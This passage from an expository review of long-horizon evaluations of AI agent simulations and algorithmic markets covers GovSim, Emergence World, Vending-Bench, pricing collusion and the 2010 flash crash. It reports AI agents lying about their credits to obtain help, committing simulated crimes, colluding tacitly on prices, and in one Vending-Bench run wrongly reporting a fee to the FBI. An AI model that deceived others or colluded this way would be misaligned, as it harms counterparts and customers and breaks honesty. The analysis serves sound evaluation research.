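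In the fishery, CFD caught nearly as much as Theory of Scene, 525 units against 550. But when Yuan and colleagues ran the fishery for 120 rounds, Theory of Scene kept the lake full until the last few rounds, longer than CFD or HypMinds did. In the 12-round games, the stock was already falling under every method except Theory of Scene, so an evaluator who tracked the stock as well as the catch would have had good reason to doubt CFD.

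Theory of Scene also failed in the other two versions. Half of its runs had ended by round 12 in the pasture and by round 28 in the polluted river. There was no sign of collapse in the stock level beforehand, because in ordinary rounds the agents took almost exactly half of the resource, which was the sustainable amount. Then, in a single round, they divided all of it among themselves instead of half.

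These collapses look like chance events with roughly the same odds in every round. If half of runs end by round 12, the constant risk is about 5.6% per round. If half end by round 28, it is about 2.4%. At those rates, the resource should last for an average of 74% and 88% of a 12-round game, close to the 72% and 85% in the table. An evaluator who treated each collapse as evidence of a risk per round would therefore have had most of the information needed to predict the long games from the 12-round ones. At 2.4% per round, only about 5% of runs would reach round 120.

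The agents must also have made their mistake together. If four of them took a fifth of a full resource and the other took its usual tenth, 10 units would remain and double to 20, so the resource collapses only if all five slip in the same round. If they slipped independently, each would have to do so in more than half of all rounds to produce a collapse rate of 5.6%, which doesn't fit their near-perfect behaviour the rest of the time. Five copies of one model, given the same situation, probably tend to make the same mistake at once. Ross and colleagues found a similar danger in the correlated errors of AI traders. Replacing one of the five agents with a different model would be an easy way to test this.

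### Emptying the lake on purpose

Emptying the lake at the end of a run can be a reasonable choice rather than a failure, because the agents knew how long the game would last and fish left after the last round are worth nothing to them. A group with a full lake gets 100 units instead of 50 by taking everything in round 120. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat Theory of Scene's late drop in the fishery as sensible planning and the earlier losses under CFD and HypMinds as real collapses.

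A group that empties a full lake in round 119 gets 100 units over the last two rounds, compared with 150 if it waits until round 120. But a single agent might take more than its share early if it expects the others to do so.

Changing the announced number of rounds would show whether agents empty the lake because they expect the game to end. If they empty it around round 60 when they expect 60 rounds and around round 120 when they expect 120, they are planning for the end. If both groups empty it around round 40, they are not. An experimenter could also hide the end by stopping the game with a small, fixed probability after each round.

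Simulated markets have the same problem, because a seller that knows when the simulation ends has little reason to restock just before then. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the original version of the vending machine simulation, reduces this problem by counting unsold goods at their wholesale price in the final score.

### Five towns over 15 days

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, studied a much richer simulation, a virtual town built by their company, Emergence AI. It has more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 tools for agents. Agents need energy to stay alive. They can transfer credits to one another, pass laws and vote to remove a member. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the software lets agents commit them.

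Akkil and colleagues set up five towns of ten agents each, with the same roles and starting resources but different language models. The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a blog post about the same study:

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 352 |
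| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all died within 7 days) | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all died in about 4 days) | 183 |

The agents in the GPT-5-mini town died because they didn't do what they needed to survive, but an evaluator who watched for only a day or two might have called the town peaceful. The town resembles the firm that keeps a steady price while its cash runs out. A chart of the agents' energy would probably have shown the problem before the first death.

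The Claude town also looks worse on a measure other than crime. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the credit records and found 18 cases in which a Claude agent asked for help by falsely claiming to have no credits, more than in any other town.

### The same model in mixed company

Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with others. This table shows crimes as a percentage of all actions:

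| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok agents became more restrained because most of their neighbours broke few rules. The drop is large, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The all-Grok town also lasted only about four days, so the two rates cover different stages of a town's life.

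The evidence that Claude agents learned bad behaviour from other agents is much weaker. Emergence AI claims in a blog post that they "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when mixed with agents running on other models. According to the paper, Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. That count excludes intimidation, but three crimes are too few to show that the agents learned from the others.

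Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town. (The blog post gives a total of 352 for that town.) An average over the whole population would hide how much of the disorder came from these two agents. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. But according to the blog post, crime levelled off when seven agents died, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, so there may have been fewer offenders left.

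### Tipping points or early signs?

Akkil and colleagues report in their paper that the towns' crime counts had clearly diverged within the first week and that the type of outcome was essentially fixed by then. In the Gemini town, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate throughout the 15 days, with no sign of a sudden change. These findings are more hopeful than Emergence AI's blog post, where the company claims that agent societies reach sudden "tipping points" rather than declining gradually, so an operator who monitors them may intervene too late.

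This suggests that a week can sometimes be long enough, but it doesn't show that data from the first week can predict the second week. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had no survivors by the end of the first week, so they had no second week to predict. Crime was also a poor guide to survival, since everyone survived in the town with the most crime and everyone died in a town with two crimes. A harder test would be to use the first week of a new mixed town to predict how many agents will be alive at the end. Akkil and colleagues describe early prediction as a promising goal that they have not achieved.

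They ran each type of town several times and say the broad pattern was consistent, but they present detailed results from only one run of each. They used their own company's simulation and chose cheaper models instead of each developer's best. The results are useful examples of what can happen over two weeks, but they don't establish how often it happens.

### When one agent loses track

A market can also fail late because a seller loses track of its business. In the original Vending-Bench, a single agent ran a vending machine without competitors for up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

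Failures often began when an agent assumed that its goods had arrived on the morning of the delivery date, tried to stock the machine and got an error because they were still on the way. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but one agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In another run, o3-mini stopped using its tools correctly around message 757 and did nothing useful for the remaining 1,200 or so messages.

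Short tests can easily miss a breakdown like that. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) showed a slide comparing the 2,000 turns per run in later versions of the benchmark with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks listed.

A full memory can't explain all of these failures. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the number of steps in a task is separate from the amount of text a model can take in at once. Backlund and Petersson showed each model only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, although the models could take in at least 100,000. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped making sales after 8 days on average, well before its history reached that limit on day 32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued for an average of 51 days after reaching the limit. Backlund and Petersson also found that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger limit.

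The paper also cites a correlation of only 0.167 between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped. This is weak evidence because it compares averages for nine models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to about 0.81. The timing of individual failures is stronger evidence.

An agent can recover from a breakdown. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up at message 245, but much later it noticed that a delivery had arrived after its failed attempt to restock, and it began selling again.

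These results are from early 2025, and newer models run the business much better. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 after a simulated year against two rivals, in which all three could email one another. But a high average doesn't rule out an occasional breakdown.

### A threshold inside a single agent

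An agent may fail abruptly when it has too much to keep track of. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested this with puzzles in which a single agent moves objects between rooms and containers. They varied how many things the agent had to track and compared its notes with the true state of the puzzle after every step.

In the puzzles with the simplest links between steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and always failed with 20 or more. A finer test placed its threshold at about 14. The threshold was about 10 for Llama-3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai say stronger models reach the threshold later, but GPT-4o mini did better here than the larger GPT-4o.

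When an agent failed near the threshold, its notes usually became unreliable before it attempted its first impossible move, with a median lead of two steps. Song and Cai use "phase transition" to mean a sharp drop in success between the settings they tested. Their thresholds apply to particular models, puzzles and note-taking methods, so the threshold of 14 isn't a general limit for agents.

### Breakdown or market effect?

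Suppose an experimenter increases the number of AI sellers from 5 to 20, and the market collapses at about 14. Competition could explain this collapse threshold, but each seller also has more rivals to keep track of and might have failed for that reason even if those rivals had been harmless.

GovSim has this problem when more agents share the same 100 units. With 50 agents, every method except Theory of Scene had nearly collapsed. The sustainable share per agent fell from 10 units to 1, but each agent also had to consider 49 others instead of 4, and some methods required it to predict what all of them would do. With 100 agents, 48% of HypMinds decisions were lost because the agent's answer was too long or unreadable. Some of the apparent failure to cooperate may therefore come from agents not producing a usable answer.

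*AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Several changes to the experiment would help:

| Test | If the seller has lost track | If the market is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace its rivals with the same number of simple programs that hold steady prices | It still fails | It survives |
| Compare its notes on cash, stock and orders with the simulator's records | The notes go wrong before its decisions do | The notes stay accurate |
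| Before it goes bankrupt, clear its history and give it correct figures | It recovers | It keeps losing money |

The first test is the most useful because it removes the competition while keeping the seller's workload the same. Checking whether sellers fail together is less informative, because copies of one model with the same workload may all lose track at about the same time, just as the GovSim agents all divided the wrong amount in the same round.

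Both causes can also be present. In *Agent Bazaar*, where the cheapest seller can take most of the customers, a confused seller that prices its goods below cost might drive healthy rivals out of business. An experimenter could test for this by replacing the first seller to become confused with a simple program and rerunning the market several times. If the other sellers then usually survive, one seller's confusion started the collapse and competition spread it.

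## Slow learning and sudden crashes in deployed algorithms

Sellers used pricing software long before language models could run a shop. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices. Real markets therefore provide a longer record of how algorithms interact than experiments with AI agents do, but researchers can't rerun a real market or inspect most of the software.

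### How simple programs learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and could see only what both had charged in the previous period. The programs had no information about demand, no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

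They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, so each table had 3,375 cells. A cell Q(s, p) estimates the future profit from charging price p after the pair of prices s. When the program charges p and earns a profit π, it updates that one cell:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ × highest Q in the new situation].

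Here α is the weight on new experience (0.15 in the main experiment), and δ is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's.

To fill the table, a program must sometimes try prices that look bad. In period t, each program picked a random price with probability e<sup>−βt</sup>, where β was 0.000004. It still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% after a million.

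The programs' prices ended up well above the competitive price, where neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. On average, their profits were 85% of the way from competitive profits to monopoly profits. With other values of α and β, this figure ranged from 70% to 90%.

Calvano and colleagues counted a run as settled when neither program's preferred price had changed, in any situation, for 100,000 periods. With typical settings, runs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is 97 years at one price an hour or about 19 months at one a minute.

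Much of this delay was a design choice, because these programs can't settle until they nearly stop choosing at random, and the experimenters set how quickly that happens. Calvano and colleagues say they deliberately used slow learners. Mark 0, by contrast, settles slowly near its threshold because the push in either direction is weak there.

Early profits were also misleading. They started out fairly high because random prices are, on average, above the competitive level, so an evaluator who checked only the first few thousand periods might have reported collusion between programs that had learned almost nothing.

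Different pairs of programs settled on different outcomes. Both programs charged the same constant price in only 28% of runs, and in 24% prices followed a two-step cycle. But in 92% of runs, once a pair had finished learning, it returned to its own long-run prices from every possible starting point. Chance early in a run therefore had a lasting effect on the pair's prices.

### Do the programs punish price cuts?

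To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The first program's price cut lost it money in more than 95% of cases, so the researchers concluded that the programs had learned to deter cheating by punishing it.

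Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this explanation. They confirm that the high prices are robust, but after testing trained programs with learning switched off, they conclude that the return to high prices doesn't by itself reveal a punishment strategy. In their account, some price cuts would be profitable, and prices stay high because the programs never try them.

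Whatever sustains the high prices is specific to each pair of programs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained programs with new partners, coordination fell by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop with learning switched on, from 85% of the possible extra profit to about 20%, but their programs then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) tested this with random assignment and found that keeping the same partner raises prices, even when retaliation is impossible.

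A regulator who tests a market just after one seller replaces its software might find healthy competition that lasts only until the programs adapt to each other again.

### Newer programs need fewer rounds

Q-learning treats its 15 prices as unrelated labels, so a profitable result at $1.80 doesn't change its estimate for $1.79. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used neural networks that also apply each result to nearby prices and explore mainly where their estimates are uncertain. These programs could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, or six years at one period an hour. In 36% of Frick's tests, the other program's reaction made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the program that cut its price typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

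Language models settle on prices even faster. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters in almost the same simulated market. Two sellers instructed to value future profit settled at $1.80 after an average of 195 rounds, or about eight days at one round an hour. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. The model may have had a head start, since its training text probably included economics textbooks that discuss price wars.

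The figures of 195 and 850,000 don't measure quite the same thing. Keppo and colleagues counted prices as settled once all sellers had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, a thousandth of the time Calvano and colleagues required. Keppo's team also ended each run at that point, so they couldn't see whether the high prices would have lasted.

Larger groups of sellers took longer:

| Sellers | Rounds to settle | Price | Above $1.47 | Above the competitive price for that many sellers |
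|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The last column is a recalculation. Keppo and colleagues compare every group with $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers, but more sellers should compete harder. In their market, the competitive price satisfies

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q),

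where 1 is the unit cost and q is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller. If the demand formula stays the same as sellers join, the competitive price is about $1.37 with three sellers and $1.31 with five. The price that maximises the three sellers' joint profit is $2.00, exactly what they charged on average.

On the recalculated figures, five sellers still price noticeably above the competitive level, although Keppo and colleagues conclude that they stay close to it. The $1.51 is an average of only the lowest price in each run's final round. High prices still weaken with more than three sellers, but the rule for deciding that prices have settled also gets stricter as sellers are added, because one stray price restarts the count of 100 rounds.

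Differences between sellers can also bring high prices down. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one of two sellers aimed only for immediate profit, and 7% above when one had no access to its rival's past prices. Mixing large and small models made little difference to the final price, but the price took 458 rounds to settle.

A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled within 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues think the two kinds of program can't interpret each other's signals. The runs may instead have been too short, at least when the Q-learning program could keep learning. A thousand rounds may be plenty for a language model, but the Q-learning program's table has 3,375 cells, too many to visit even once in that time.

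### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same slow rise in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities in real time, so the data cover every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. Pricing software that its vendors describe as AI became widely available there in 2017.

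No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software, so Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in three pricing habits: how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

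Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station with better managers might both buy the software and earn more. Assad and colleagues therefore based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software. A brand's decision affects whether its stations adopt, but shouldn't depend on any one station's manager.

Adopting the software raised the average margin, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 9%. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, if both did. This suggests that the increase didn't come only from better predictions of demand or wholesale costs, which should have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

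The estimates vary between versions of the study. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises a later version, which used four habits instead of three and classed only about 20% of stations as adopters. In that version, margins rose 15% overall and almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. An MSI (2024) notice for a talk by Ershov gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024 keeps the main finding, that margins in these markets rise only if all the stations adopt.

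The 2021 version also estimates when the changes appeared in markets where both stations adopted:

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Change in chance of matching a price cut within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 percentage points |
| 7–12 months | +1.2 | +8 percentage points |
| Over 12 months | +3.9 | +23 percentage points |

Assad and colleagues conclude that margins began to rise about a year after adoption, because the earlier increases were too small to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. But the estimates look more like a gradual rise than a one-year wait followed by a jump. They are also imprecise. The last one is compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. Most of the adopters switched in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, which is too early to tell whether margins had stopped rising.

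Margins showed little change over six months. By then, matching of price cuts had clearly become faster, but matching of price increases hadn't become more common. The faster matching is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Assad and colleagues had used faster reactions to identify adopters.

The delay fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. Programs that simply failed to compete would probably have raised margins at once. But human cartels in bread, vitamins and Australian petrol also took a long time to raise prices, so the delay doesn't show whether programs or people were learning. Assad and colleagues don't know which algorithms the stations used, or whether competing stations bought the same one. They also know of no direct evidence that any company broke competition law.

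The match with the simulations is also loose. Frick notes that these stations changed prices about once an hour, which makes a year roughly 8,800 periods, about a hundredth of the 850,000 that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed. Commercial software has an advantage because it trains on past data before it sets any prices. The 2020 experiment correctly predicted the direction of the change and that it would be slow, but it was a poor guide to when the change would happen.

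Other markets may follow different patterns. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on Amazon that found price changes consistent with tacit collusion. It also cites a study in which faster software at only some sellers raised prices at all of them. Assad and colleagues found no such effect when only one of two petrol stations adopted pricing software.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Trading algorithms can also fail within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5–6% and then rebounded almost as fast. Wang and Saxena put the temporary loss at nearly a trillion dollars.

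Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September. It gives this sequence:

1. **2:32 pm.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
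2. **2:41 pm.** High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought many of the first contracts and began to sell them again. As volume rose, the fund's program sold faster.
3. **2:45 pm.** Few other buyers were left. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The futures price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.
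4. **2:45:28 pm.** An automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed, and soon began to recover.
5. **By 3 pm.** Most individual shares were back near their earlier prices, although some had briefly traded for a cent or for $100,000. Exchanges and regulators later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The feedback arose because the program set its sales as a share of recent trading volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with a 9% target sells 9,000 in the next minute. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000 a minute, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company took price and time into account and lasted more than five hours.

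Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their usual pattern of trading when prices fell. That pattern had caused no trouble on the previous days, but it made this fall worse. A longer test on calm days would therefore have helped little, whereas a test with one very large seller that ignored price might have exposed the problem. Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, may also have contributed. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to it, and US authorities linked that trading to the crash.

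Wang and Saxena cite an agent-based model that supports the leading explanation of the crash, though this support came after the event.

The quick recovery makes this crash very different from Mark 0's collapsed state. In Mark 0, people who lose their jobs stop buying, so the collapse removes the income that a recovery would need. In 2010, investors outside the futures market still had their money and still thought the companies were worth roughly as much as they had been at lunchtime. Once the selling eased, they had good reason to buy, which in the landscape picture returned the market to the bottom of the same valley.

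Safeguards were partly responsible for the recovery, however. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the cancelled trades spared some investors potentially permanent losses. In a market with neither safeguard, a crash of the same length might bankrupt traders who would have been solvent again 20 minutes later.

### AI agents in today's markets

Language-model agents now trade with real money on several services. Wang and Saxena report that customers of the brokerage Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts run by AI agents by September 2026. That number doesn't measure how much money the agents control or how often they trade, which both matter more to the risk of a crash. In retail pricing, Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to help set some domestic fares and that Anthropic let its Claude model set prices in a small real shop. They add that such uses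 are too recent to have produced much public data.

In mid-2026, the Bank of England warned that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they herd or make correlated decisions. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

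Safeguards are scarce in published designs for AI traders as well. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 designs, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven had released their code, and none of the seven enforced, independently of the model, a loss limit or a cap on holdings. But none of the released code could place real orders, so commercial services may have protections that these designs lack.

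The warnings rest largely on simulations and older crashes. Wang and Saxena's evidence that hundreds of AI traders could cause a crash comes from a simulated market. Two of the real events they compare it with predate language models: the crash of 2010 and a fake press release in 2000 that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

Today's AI agents have been trading for so short a time that even a record with no crashes would prove little. If they caused a major crash once every five years on average, there would still be an 82% chance of none in the first year. Crashes may also become more likely, because the number of agents is growing and a market can be safe with 100 of them but not with 400.

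When something goes wrong, people can also intervene: developers can change a model, brokers can suspend accounts and exchanges can cancel trades. These interventions make real markets safer than simulations that run without them, but they also hide what the agents would have done otherwise. It may also be hard to tell whether AI agents were involved in a failure. Assad and colleagues had to infer from changes in petrol stations' behaviour which ones used pricing software, and investigators could have similar trouble working out which orders in a falling market came from AI agents.

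## How to test whether an evaluation ran long enough

A first year without a crash is weak evidence that AI traders are safe. Quantifying the same reasoning shows how strong the evidence is from any test without a collapse.

### Counting quiet rounds

Suppose a collapse is equally likely in every round and takes τ rounds on average to arrive. The probability that n separate runs of T rounds all miss it is

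e<sup>−nT/τ</sup>.

If τ is 2,000, twenty runs of 100 rounds have a 37% chance of missing the collapse. Sixty such runs reduce the chance to 5%, as do six runs of 1,000 rounds, because only the total number of rounds matters.

Run length starts to matter if the market has to weaken before it can fail. Suppose sellers' starting cash makes a collapse impossible for the first L rounds, and the risk is constant after that. For runs longer than L, the probability of missing the collapse is

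e<sup>−n(T − L)/τ</sup>.

If L is 300, runs of 100 rounds never show a collapse, however many there are. With a budget of 4,000 rounds, four runs of 1,000 rounds all miss the collapse 25% of the time, while a single run of 4,000 misses it 16% of the time. Evaluators still need more than one run, in case different runs settle differently.

Evaluators rarely know τ, but they can work backwards from their results. If each run has a probability p of collapsing, n runs all stay healthy with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with n healthy runs at 95% confidence:

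p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

In *Agent Bazaar*, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers had no bankruptcies in three simulated years when shoppers compared three sellers. With three healthy runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of at least one bankruptcy in a year is 63%, so the record is compatible with bankruptcies in most years. The 15 sellers are not 15 separate tests, because sellers in one market can drive one another out of business. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 29 healthy runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

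### One long run or many short ones?

An evaluator also needs to know whether a market has finished its transient. Vandin and colleagues built a tool, MultiVeStA, that estimates this from a single long run:

1. Simulate 128 batches of 16 steps, or 2,048 steps in total, and average the measured quantity within each batch.
2. Ignore the first four batches, which the starting conditions affect most.
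3. Check whether the other 124 averages follow a bell curve, and whether each one is only weakly related to the next.
4. If either check fails, merge the batches in pairs and simulate as many steps again. This gives 128 batches of twice the length. Then return to step 2.

When both checks pass, the tool treats all the steps so far as the transient. It can then either continue the same run and average what follows, or start many separate runs, each twice as long as the transient, and discard the first half of each. A single long run goes through the transient only once, which is a big advantage if the transient is long, but separate runs can run in parallel.

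If the batch averages hardly vary, the tool treats the system as having reached a fixed value and skips both checks. This could mislead an evaluator of AI markets who measures only prices. A seller that keeps its price at exactly 1.50 while its cash runs out would pass immediately. Its cash balance would fail, because each batch average would be lower than the one before. The transient can differ between quantities, so evaluators should test every quantity that could put a seller out of business.

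Vandin and colleagues check for ergodicity by comparing the average from one long run with the average from many separate runs. They tested this check on a simulated betting market with two traders, where the price eventually settles around one trader's belief, either 0.2 or 0.5, depending on how the bets turn out. One long run gave an average of 0.498, while 2,604 separate runs gave 0.426. The difference implies that about a quarter of the separate runs settled around 0.2. In another version of the market, with only one long-run outcome, the two methods gave 0.4027 and 0.4035.

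An evaluator who can't do thousands of runs can still use a few to check whether the market always settles around the same price. With the odds in that betting market, three runs would all settle around the same price 44% of the time, but ten runs would do so only 6% of the time.

A metastable market can pass all these checks because its ordinary fluctuations look just like those of a market that has settled permanently. Suppose its healthy state lasts a million rounds on average and the tool estimates a transient of 2,048 rounds. The first 20 separate runs would contain 81,920 rounds in total, and there is a 92% chance that none would collapse.

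### A transient of four million steps

The time allowed for the transient can seem generous and still be far too short. Vandin and colleagues re-examined a simulated betting market that Kets and colleagues published in 2014. Three agents repeatedly bet on whether an event will happen, and they believe its probability is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Each agent's bets depend almost entirely on the market price, with only 1% weight on its own belief, so money changes hands very slowly.

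Kets and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times for 100,000 steps, discarded the first 90,000 and averaged the rest. When the true probability is 0.6, their settings give these shares of the money:

| Agent's belief | Average over steps 90,001–100,000 | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 66.8% |
| 0.8 | 39.2% | 33.2% |

The published results suggested that all three agents could keep some money in the long run, but a later mathematical proof showed that at most two can. By MultiVeStA's estimate, the transient lasted more than 4 million steps, over 40 times as many as Kets and colleagues had discarded. Running the market 1,000 times didn't correct the results, because every run had the same bias.

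Using the correct margin of error, Vandin and colleagues found small but real gaps between the average price and the true probability. Kets and colleagues had also concluded that the two match, but they had judged their uncertainty by the spread between individual runs' averages. The average of 1,000 runs is about 32 times as precise as the average of one run.

The number of runs needed can also change during a simulation. In a large simulated economy, Vandin and colleagues needed up to 378 runs to estimate unemployment and bankruptcies with the precision they wanted, and they needed the most runs for steps 100 to 200. The original study had used 100 runs throughout. Vandin and colleagues also cite a review of 55 agent-based models in management research, most of which had too few runs to support their conclusions.

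### Disturbing the market

Starting some runs in a damaged market is a quicker way to find a second stable state than waiting for a market to reach it by chance, which may take a very long time. For example, every seller could start with 500 in cash and a price of 2 in one set of *Agent Bazaar* runs, and with 100 in cash and a price below cost in another. If the two sets end with different prices and balances, the market may have two stable states. The damaged markets may also just need more time to recover, in which case the gap between the two sets should still be shrinking when the runs end.

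In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the starting size of a community of GPT-4o agents to estimate how much damage it can survive. The residents work in three factories and need about one unit of resources a day to stay alive. They can give resources away, attack one another or pay to add a new resident. Zhang and colleagues started communities with 3, 6, 12, 18, 27 or 33 residents and calculated the average change in population from each size.

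A population size is an equilibrium if the average change there is zero. It is stable if smaller communities grow and larger ones shrink towards it. It is a tipping point if communities just below it shrink further. The distance between the stable size and the tipping point is roughly the number of residents a community can lose before it is likely to collapse.

This method doesn't require a healthy community to collapse, because every day of every run adds information about the average change. But it assumes that population size alone determines what happens next. A community of 12 with a month's savings has much better prospects than one with a day's savings.

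Raising a control parameter and then lowering it can reveal hysteresis, as it did in the opinion experiments, but a market that responds slowly will also trace a loop. To tell the difference, the evaluator can repeat the sweep at half the speed. A loop caused only by slow response should shrink, while real hysteresis should remain unless the sweep is so slow that random fluctuations have time to move the market from one state to the other.

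An evaluator can also shock the market, for instance by removing half of every seller's cash, and increase the shock until the market no longer recovers. Each run has to continue well past the shock, since unemployment in some Mark 0 economies rose only after the shock was over. The recovery time also helps the evaluator choose a run length. If the effect of a small shock halves every 50 rounds, a quarter of it is left after 100 rounds and about 0.1% after 500. Any similar effect of the starting conditions should fade at the same rate.

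### What a survival curve adds

The formula e<sup>−nT/τ</sup> assumes that the risk of failure is the same in every round. A Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which estimates the share of runs still healthy after each round, can test this assumption. It also uses data from runs that stopped before failing.

Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs. One collapses in round 40, a technical fault stops another in round 60, and a third collapses in round 80. Nine of the ten runs survived round 40. Eight were still going when round 80 began, and seven of those survived it. The estimated survival rate after round 80 is therefore 9/10 × 7/8, or about 79%.

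If the risk of failure is constant, the same fraction of the remaining runs fails in each round. A short test makes the market look safer than it is if most failures come late, and exaggerates the long-run danger if most come early.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) plots such curves for 84,540 runs of a test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting for two. About 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step. If the remaining agents had kept taking it at that rate, 72% would have done so by the end, but only about one in six did.

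The curves differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, almost constant risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second group of failures late in the run, which a ten-step test could have missed. When Bogdanov and colleagues told agents to act as a child instead of an adult, the odds of giving in at any step were almost nine times as high.

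Giving up a marshmallow differs from a market collapse, and these agents knew how long they had to wait. The method would still work for markets if there were enough failures to draw a curve, but three runs are too few to tell whether the risk is rising or falling.

### Warning signs and false alarms

Critical slowing down might warn an evaluator before a collapse. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes the standard way to detect this slowing. A program moves a window along the record and, at each position, calculates the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the next. It raises an alarm if these two measures rise strongly enough over time.

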